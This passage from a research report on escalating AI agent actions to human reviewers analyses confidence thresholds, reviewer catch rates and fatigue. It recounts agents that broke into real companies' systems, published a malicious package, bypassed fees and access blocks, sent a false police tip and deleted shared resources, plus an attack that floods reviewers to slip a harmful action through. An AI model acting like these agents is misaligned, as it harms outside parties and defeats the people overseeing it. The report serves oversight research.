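In the version with cheap steps, Shaikh also tested a rule that compared handing over immediately with finishing the task, without accounting for what the model might learn along the way. Under this rule, the model handed over 68% of tasks, compared with 40% under the best policy, and had lower accuracy and a higher cost.

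Waiting to escalate is useful only if the agent's chance of success becomes clearer during the run. In Shaikh's simulation, successful and failing runs became easy to tell apart within a few steps. By contrast, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors of real programming agents could barely distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same task. If an agent learns nothing about its chances as it works, it should escalate either at the start or not at all, because waiting only adds wasted work.

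Shaikh also tested early handover with two real models on 257 short programming problems. Alone, the small model solved 62% and the larger one 81%. When the small model handed over as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%, the pair solved 75%. It handed over 37% of the problems, on average less than a third of the way through its answer. The two models together wrote about as many tokens as the small model had written alone, though the larger model's tokens take more compute. This test used one constant threshold, so it does not show how much a changing one would add. The helper was also a model, and unlike a human reviewer, it had no queue of other cases and did not need time to work out what the agent had been doing.

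The seriousness of an error can also change during a run. While an agent is drafting an email to customers, a mistake may be only twice as bad as asking for a review, because someone can still correct the draft. Chow's rule then gives a threshold of 50%. Once the agent is about to send the email, the same mistake might be 50 times as bad as asking for a review, and the threshold would be 98%. An agent that was 90% confident throughout should therefore write the draft without asking but escalate before sending it.

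## Harmful actions taken with high confidence

Referring low-confidence cases to humans prevents harm only if agents have low confidence in their harmful actions, and some kinds of error come with high confidence. An agent that asks a person before sending an email when it is 90% confident will still send a bad email without asking when it is 99.9% confident. Several incidents from 2025 and 2026 partly show how confident agents were when they did harm, because investigators could read what some of the agents wrote at the time and question the models afterwards.

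### Errors that repeat

A confidence score can be based on how often an agent's repeated attempts agree. If ten attempts split evenly between two answers, the score is low and the case goes to a person. If all ten give the same wrong answer, the score is perfect and the agent acts on that answer.

Take a task with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. If the agent is right with probability *p*, two independent attempts agree with probability

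*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement comes to 82% both for an agent that is right 90% of the time and for one that is right 10% of the time, because it depends on how much the answers vary, not on which of them is correct. In the terms of the bias-variance experiments described earlier, sampling detects variance but not bias. Extra attempts make the measure of agreement more precise, but they still don't detect bias.

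Errors like this were common in Mehta's experiment, especially in the most consistent model. Other confidence scores can also miss them. An agent that has misread an instruction will probably judge its work by the same misreading. A predictor trained on past outcomes can do better because its training data identify the wrong answers, but only for kinds of error that someone has already noticed.

### Facts, permission and consequences

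Before an agent deletes a file, it can be uncertain about the facts (whether this is the right file), about permission (whether the user wanted it deleted) and about consequences (whether anyone else needs it). Suppose it is 99% sure of the facts, but the chance that it has permission is 70% and the chance that the deletion is harmless is 95%. If these are independent, there is a 66% chance that the deletion is acceptable, but a confidence score that reflects only the facts would be 99%.

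In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described several cases from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The agent may have been right that these branches were old, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

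Another agent met a login error and searched settings files for other access tokens. If a token works, the agent learns that it can log in, but not whether it is allowed to use that token. A third agent, told to "cancel my job", found the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete it. Here the uncertainty was partly about a fact, namely which job belonged to the user, so a score that compared the best match with the next best might have caught the mistake.

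Anthropic calls most such behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. It separates this from honest mistakes about how much an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. Anthropic does not report how confident the agents were, so the log does not establish whether a confidence threshold would have stopped them. Permission is hard to judge even for a model dedicated to the task. Anthropic's automated reviewer for blocking such actions missed 17% of 52 real examples. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent.

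### A real company with a fictional company's name

The fullest evidence comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026, after its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models' mistakes began with false information from the people running the tests, who told them they had no internet access when a configuration error had left it open. The instructions also did not list which systems the models were allowed to attack.

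In a test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of that company's users, read private data and deleted an account. The real company was also mistaken for the target in three other runs of the test.

Anthropic later replayed parts of the run and interrupted the model to ask it questions. Its answers show separately what it believed about the facts and what it thought it was allowed to do.

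| Question | Opus 4.7's answers |
|---|---|
| Is this a real operating company? | 89% yes, 11% unsure |
| Are you authorised to access this system? | 75% yes, 25% unsure |
| What is this system? (average probability given to each option) | 47% a real company, by arrangement with the organisers; 27% built for the exercise; 25% a real company with no connection to it |

The model correctly believed that the company was real but wrongly believed that it had permission to attack it. Whether a confidence threshold would have helped depends on how the question was worded. In one replay, Opus 4.7 gave a 95% chance that it was authorised, which would have passed a 90% threshold. When it had to divide its probability among three explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the one under which the attack was plainly unauthorised, so a 90% threshold would have referred the case to a human. These figures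 come from different points in the run, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

Sampling the model's responses repeatedly would probably have revealed little doubt about whether it had permission. When Anthropic replayed key moments, doubts about ownership or authorisation appeared in the model's reasoning only 1.5% of the time. If replays are independent, there is an 86% chance that ten of them would show no such doubts. The model's actions varied more, and it touched the real site in about 69% of replays. But agents often vary their actions on harmless tasks too, so a monitor that escalated every such difference would raise many false alarms.

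Better information about the facts did not change the model's behaviour. The rate of action stayed at 67% when a registration record showed that the company had existed for years. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read from the site. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 almost never raised the question of who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system. When asked, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not.

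### Doubt that disappeared before the harm

Claude Mythos 5 had to attack a fictional company and read in a document that one of its employees would regularly install a certain software package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. The model published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

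The model expressed doubt beforehand. When it tried to register with PyPI, it wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objects that the model reasoned itself out of its own correct conclusion.

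Anthropic stopped replays of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility changed greatly over time.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Just after the model chose its plan, near action 70 | About 88% |
| Up to about action 170 | About 60% |
| Action 250 | About 15% |
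| Publication of the package, near action 1,400 | Near zero |

A person who received the case near action 70 could have stopped the plan before the model harmed anyone. Checks usually come just before publication, but by then the agent was almost certain. An earlier check would be safer for an action that nobody can undo. Part of the drop in acknowledgement came when the software condensed the earlier transcript into a summary to save space. Acknowledgement rose again to about 40% after a second condensation, but the package had already been published.

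Mythos 5's answers about possible harm also depended on who was asking and how. At the point of registration, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and cut it to 1–2% or less. Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. It admitted possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read the answer (27% compared with 13%).

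Even the lower estimate of 1% should have been enough to refer the action to a human. Under Chow's rule, a 5% chance of attacking a real target justifies a review if such an attack is more than 20 times as bad as the review. At 1%, the attack would have to be more than 100 times as bad, and publishing malicious software to real users surely is. A flat threshold of 90% would have allowed the action, because the model was at least 95% confident that nothing real was at stake. A threshold that took account of harm could have worked if the system had obtained the model's probability estimate and had information on how much harm was possible.

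A score from a model outside the run might also have helped. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the original run, without the earlier context. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original copy clearly did so in its reasoning only three times. But a second model is not independent if it reads the first one's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions with access to that reasoning and about 50% without it.

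It is less clear whether the model had doubts that it never wrote down. Anthropic examined 234 actions for which the written reasoning described the environment as simulated, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. For 44 of them, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. A probe might find a warning in the same activity, but this experiment does not show that it would.

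Mythos 5's behaviour also varied between runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Comparing whole runs could reveal this variation, although at that rate three further runs would include no such actions about half the time. The comparison would also require a safe copy of the environment, because rerunning the task on real systems could repeat the harm.

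### Agents that tried to stop

In the third incident, an unreleased research model went looking for its target after the target shut down automatically during the exercise. The model then wrote about 50,000 tokens while testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It treated nearby machines as targets meant for other competitors and broke into several systems that belonged to outsiders.

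In this case sampling might well have worked. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. At that rate, at least two of ten independent replays would reach a different conclusion about three times in four, putting agreement below a 90% threshold. With only three replays, all would be wrong 42% of the time. Timing also mattered, because the model's answers about whether its targets were real varied widely while it deliberated, but during the attack it almost always denied that they were real.

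The model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped, but this may have been luck rather than a working safeguard. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

The model's behaviour changed much more when Anthropic's instructions let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays with these instructions, it always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replay started from its deliberation about the internet, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. This supports escalation, because the model often stopped when it had an acceptable way to do so.

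An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to stop even without such a change. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and issued a command to abort. The command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine, collected login details and read someone's personal information.

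A person who received the first abort request could have prevented the attack. But the model's uncertainty was about whether it could finish the task, not about the attack itself. Its reasoning described the outside systems as part of the exercise 87% of the time, raised the possibility that they were unrelated 1% of the time, and never questioned the model's authority. After the model moved on from the broken target, a confidence threshold would probably have caught few of its later actions.

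Anthropic found no sign that the agents in these incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks. An agent that did have bad goals would have no need to report doubt about actions that served them.

### Forms, fees and a deleted database

Some harmful actions looked much more ordinary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw, bypassed data restrictions and used link-shortening services to avoid a limit on a tool. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

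The best-known case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a form claiming it might have information. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

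Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

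If so, the model may have had no reason for low confidence, because it had to perform an example task and did so. The mistake was about the consequence, since real investigators could have read the tip. The model could have given a high score when asked "Did you complete the task correctly?" and might have given a different one when asked "Could a person act on this as if it were true?" This is a guess, because neither news account reports whether the model showed any doubt.

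In other cases, the agent worked around an obstacle. Bot Mutiny recounts that Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool, so it exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there. Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried its database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls this "persistence". A confidence score for whether such a workaround will succeed might be high and correct. The blocked page or the fee was a sign that the agent should have asked someone, but it bears on whether the agent had permission, which such a score doesn't measure.

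The evidence is even weaker for the Replit assistant's deletion of a live database in 2025, because Rabanser and colleagues do not report how confident the assistant was. It may have lost track of the instruction forbidding the deletion, misjudged which database it was using, or been unsure and gone ahead anyway. A confidence threshold would clearly have helped only in the last case, while a block on deletions would have worked in all three. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a purchase that OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made without the user's confirmation. An agent could bypass an escalation system in the same way if it decides when to use it.

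These incidents cannot show what share of harmful actions a threshold would catch if it referred only as many cases as humans could review. Investigators looked for runs that had gone wrong, so cases in which an agent asked and someone prevented the harm are missing. Many of the confidence figures also come from questions that researchers added afterwards. The incidents are still evidence against the assumption that harmful actions reliably come with low confidence, because the agents often had no doubts, doubted the wrong thing, or no longer had doubts when they acted.

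### One error in a million

The problem is worse when a single error could be catastrophic. If an error is a million times as bad as an unnecessary review, Chow's rule gives a confidence threshold of 1 − 1/1,000,000, or 0.999999. An agent that rates its confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100 cannot express this. A rating of 99 implies a 1% risk of error, which is 10,000 times the limit, so every action would go to a person unless the agent gave a rating of 100. Ten repeated runs cannot help either, because an agent that errs once in 1,000 attempts will usually get all ten right.

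Developers could try to show by testing that actions above the threshold really are that safe. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To support a rate below *q* with 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%, which requires

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*

Showing with 95% confidence that a system makes at most one error in a million trials requires about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. Showing that a system meets the US aviation authority's target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours would require three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

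A large number of trials may provide less evidence than it appears to. The trials have to be independent, and repeating one task a million times mostly shows how the agent handles that task. They also have to resemble real use. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 did harm.

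Someone also has to notice the failures. According to Bot Mutiny, the false police tip went unnoticed for ten weeks. If checks find only half of all failures, developers need about six million trials with no detected failure. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Even finding no incidents in 141,000 independent runs would have supported only the conclusion that the rate was below about one in 47,000.

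Averages can also hide severe violations. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. A high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, however much damage it does.

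Supporters of escalation can correctly reply that it still removes ordinary errors, which are most of what users encounter. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions a day, escalation to a perfect reviewer cut errors by 64% and the total cost from the equivalent of 500 reviews to 280.

Now suppose the agent also causes a catastrophe once in every million actions, always through an action it is very confident in, and that each catastrophe costs as much as a million reviews. This adds an average of 1,000 reviews' worth of cost a day, with or without escalation. Escalation then lowers the daily total from 1,500 to 1,280, so the same drop in errors reduces the combined cost of expected harm and reviews by only 15%. If each catastrophe is ten times as bad, the reduction is about 2%. Escalation still saves the cost of 220 reviews a day, which a company could reasonably want. But a manager who tracked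 only the number of errors would greatly overestimate how much safer the agent had become.

The value of the reply therefore depends on what the agent can do. If the household's agent can spend no more than a few hundred pounds a month, ordinary mistakes account for nearly all the harm it could do, and catching most of them is a large benefit. If it can also empty the family's savings account, the most harmful payment may be one it makes with high confidence, and so without referring it to a human.

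## What human reviewers catch

Escalating a harmful action helps only if the reviewer recognises the harm. Earlier examples in this report assumed round catch rates, such as 50%. In experiments with people supervising agents, catch rates have ranged from about 5% to about 80%, depending on the kind of error, what the reviewer could see and the reviewer's skill.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

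The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to explain why automated review was becoming the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Approving the prompt did not run the command.

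Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the automated reviewer disagreed, so readers can work out how many commands both caught, only one caught, or neither caught.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

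A person checking after the automated reviewer would have added little. Testers refused about 5% of the commands it allowed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two had missed commands independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so some commands probably looked harmless to both.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may include the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers early in a session still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

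The set-up may have lowered the catch rate. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command would not have harmed them, and people doing paid tasks have a reason to finish quickly. Other features should have raised it, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and real mistakes are often less obvious than these commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it had built the automated reviewer and was defending a change to its own product. It does not report how often either side refused harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would have caught 100%. Even so, a modest bias could hardly explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

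The experiment tested frequent prompts, most of them routine. An agent that escalated only low-confidence cases would send a person far fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would deserve refusal. The person would also know that the agent was unsure. These differences should raise the catch rate above 13.6%, but the experiment does not show by how much. People can still look at a plainly dangerous command and approve it, as they did in the experiment, so designers cannot assume that a person will stop every error the agent escalates.

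### Approvals in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. Anthropic had put the figure at 93% in March. The company takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence of that, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Better evidence of carelessness comes from what users say and how they set up their agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews under time pressure. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

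*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action, with some overlap between the two. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

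Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. One likely reason is that a plan gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file changes were the most informative approval requests, while most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

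The 39% shows that people are willing to disagree with an agent, but it doesn't measure how often they catch problems. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and a plan is easy to change because the agent has done little work. The willingness to disagree is still encouraging for escalation if the agent explains its doubt as fully as it would explain a plan.

### The threshold with a weak reviewer

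When an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the catch-rate rule described earlier, 1 − *c*/(*kw*), gives a threshold of 95% for a perfect reviewer. With the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the threshold is

1 − 1/(0.136 × 20) ≈ 0.63

The table applies several catch rates to the company whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day. The saving is relative to letting the agent act alone, which costs as much as 500 reviews a day.

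| Catch rate | Best threshold | Daily saving, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 220 |
| 50% | 90% | 60 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 71% | 7 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 63% | 2 |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 0% | 0 |

If the reviewer catches 13.6% of wrong actions, the company should escalate only the 20 actions that are 60% likely to be right. About eight of them are wrong, and the reviewer would catch about one, which barely covers the cost of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer catches 5%, reviewing even an action that was certain to be wrong would only break even.

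A weak reviewer is worth more when errors cost more. If an error cost as much as 1,000 reviews, the threshold at a 13.6% catch rate would be 99.3%, and the company should escalate most of its actions. Those reviews would be worth their cost even though the reviewer would still approve 86% of the errors.

### Automation bias and rare errors

People had trouble supervising machines long before AI agents existed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of this research. One of the "ironies of automation" Bainbridge described is that when a machine takes over routine work, the people left to supervise it lose the practice they need when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor a reliable system less closely and understand less of what it is doing.

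Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence or weighing the recommendation independently. How far people rely on a system depends on their trust in it, their workload and how reliable it is. A permission prompt encourages this bias because the agent has already proposed an action and the reviewer can accept it with one click.

People also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in tasks modelled on airport baggage screening. When almost every bag is harmless, "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, so people tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was also a rare target, a single bad prompt in a session of ordinary ones.

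Escalation should reduce this problem because it makes errors more common among the cases a person sees. In the 1,000-action example, 2.5% of all actions are wrong, compared with 16% of the 100 that a perfect reviewer should receive and 40% of the 20 least certain. Reviewers have much more reason to keep looking when they find an error in about one case in six than in one in forty.

### Too many escalations

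If reviewers tire, sending them more cases could make a system less safe. Turan simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using the 125 mostly difficult actions described earlier. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
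|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A system that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through, but one that escalates everything uses up the reviewer's attention on safe actions before some of the dangerous ones arrive. An attacker could exploit this by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. With a reviewer who begins to tire after 25 cases, this attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the system escalated 88% of routine actions. When the system escalated only 26% of them, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

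Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired this way. Turan also assumed that reviewers start out perfect, which is far from Anthropic's result. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used a different simulation, also with assumed fatigue, and found that the ranking of approval policies changed with the fatigue settings. It concluded that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter.

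Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate roughly how well a system would have to choose which prompts to escalate. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 prompts in a session and catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 and 5% in the rest. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly, the reviewer catches 11% of them overall. If the system escalates only half of the prompts, the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions in that half. Escalating half is therefore better than escalating everything only if that half contains at least 65% of the dangerous actions. A random half would contain 50%, so the reviewer would catch fewer than if they had seen every prompt.

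Some apparent misses could also come from differences in how much risk people accept. Three simulated reviewers labelled Turan's 125 actions. A pragmatic one called 87 safe, and a cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree with each other more or less than these did.

### A test of selective escalation

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of selective escalation with real people. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

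One group of 34 people chose whether to approve or refuse each of the 18 actions. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and escalated the other ten to the group, including all seven unrequested ones.

| | Person reviews every action | Model escalates ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions among those reviewed | 39% | 70% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
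| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

The model saved people time without clearly changing how much they caught, since the difference of about six percentage points is small for groups of this size. The experiment could not show whether selective escalation helps over a long day in which errors are rare, because 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone and unrequested actions were common in both groups.

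Some approvals were reasonable. More than 80% of people in both groups let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, but fewer than a third let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, the group that reviewed everything blocked 68% of the unrequested actions and the other group blocked 60%. Both rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, possibly because the prompts in this study described everyday actions in plain language.

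Yan also had 35 people write rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. In 81% of their rules, they told the agent to ask first. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. People who want to be consulted may still approve most of the actions they are asked about.

### Errors that look right

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people notice faults in finished work. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it contained a silent defect that passed the check. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

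Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would have exposed few of these misses. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

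A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning can prompt closer scrutiny. An escalation is a kind of warning, which is another reason to expect reviewers to do better with rare escalations than with routine prompts.

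What reviewers catch also depends on what they see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Half of the users in those cases noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

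In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced, using one of three summaries of its work. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the process clearly, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price.

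Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it than with the original display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

People may prefer an agent's output even when it is harmful. In a survey of 300 people, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) found that 48% preferred the agent's response or considered both options equally good, although the agent's revealed more private information.

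### Where reviewers did better

Skill and feedback both seemed to help in the Python experiment. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate ones fixed 39%, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of this rise, but a company could easily give its reviewers the same kind of feedback.

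Supervising an agent can also protect people from mistakes they would make alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites with 16 manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording or stop the task. On average, people avoided the manipulation in 72% of cases when working alone and 85% when supervising. They did better when supervising for ten designs, equally well for four and worse for two. For pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults, the avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80%.

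Participants often stopped the task when the AI agent Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping can prevent harm that the reviewer has not identified, but it also leaves the task unfinished. Participants reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than when they worked alone, because many looked only at what the agent had selected.

In separate tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulative designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which were the ones supervisors handled worst. With those five, supervisors avoided the manipulation in 54% of cases on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Operator therefore asked about the right designs, but supervisors still got almost half of these cases wrong. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

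### Four conditions for oversight

Passi and Singh, whose fieldwork was published by the research organisation Data & Society, list four conditions for effective oversight. Three are the knowledge, observation and control mentioned at the start of this report. The fourth is timely intervention, which means pausing, correcting or reversing the agent's work before errors compound.

Passi and Singh argue that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done. The experiments fit this argument, since the advanced programmers knew more than the beginners and caught more defects, while a person who sees a one-line command has little to observe. Control is often limited too. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants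 wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval, rather than only accept or reject its suggestion.

Even when reviewers can see everything that agents do, the record can be so long that it is hard to check. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, so checking the answer from that record would have meant reading the equivalent of a research paper.

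Experts can make review manageable by knowing which sign to check. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to classify the leg movements of fruit flies. The lead researcher, Ryo, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in alternation when a fly walks. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds, but an error that shifted every label by one video frame could leave the plot looking normal.

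In another task, the agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of flies with a light on and off. Its answers fell within the accepted range, so a reviewer who checked only the output would have approved them. The researchers read how the agent had reached them and found that it had used a single fly to represent the group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. They discovered this after the run had finished, which was soon enough for a laboratory test but would have been too late to stop a payment.

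## Whether stepping in improves the outcome

Even a reviewer who correctly sees that a run is going wrong may be unable to improve it. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that a monitor rates at the same 82% risk of failure. In the first, a stronger model could take over and finish the task. In the second, nobody can finish it any more, perhaps because the agent has done something that cannot be undone. A threshold based on the risk of failure would trigger help for both runs, wasting it on the second, or for neither, leaving the first to fail.

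The two runs differ in their intervention value, the expected outcome of stepping in minus that of letting the agent continue.

Suppose success scores 1, failure −1 and stopping early 0, and that handing over to the stronger model subtracts 0.05. If the agent would fail in both runs, continuing scores −1 each time. In the run that the stronger model can finish, handing over scores 0.95, so the intervention value is 1.95. In the run that the stronger model would also fail, handing over scores −1.05 and the intervention value is −0.05, so the best choice is to stop.

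An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well, a cost that the earlier threshold calculations left out.

### Rescues and disruptions

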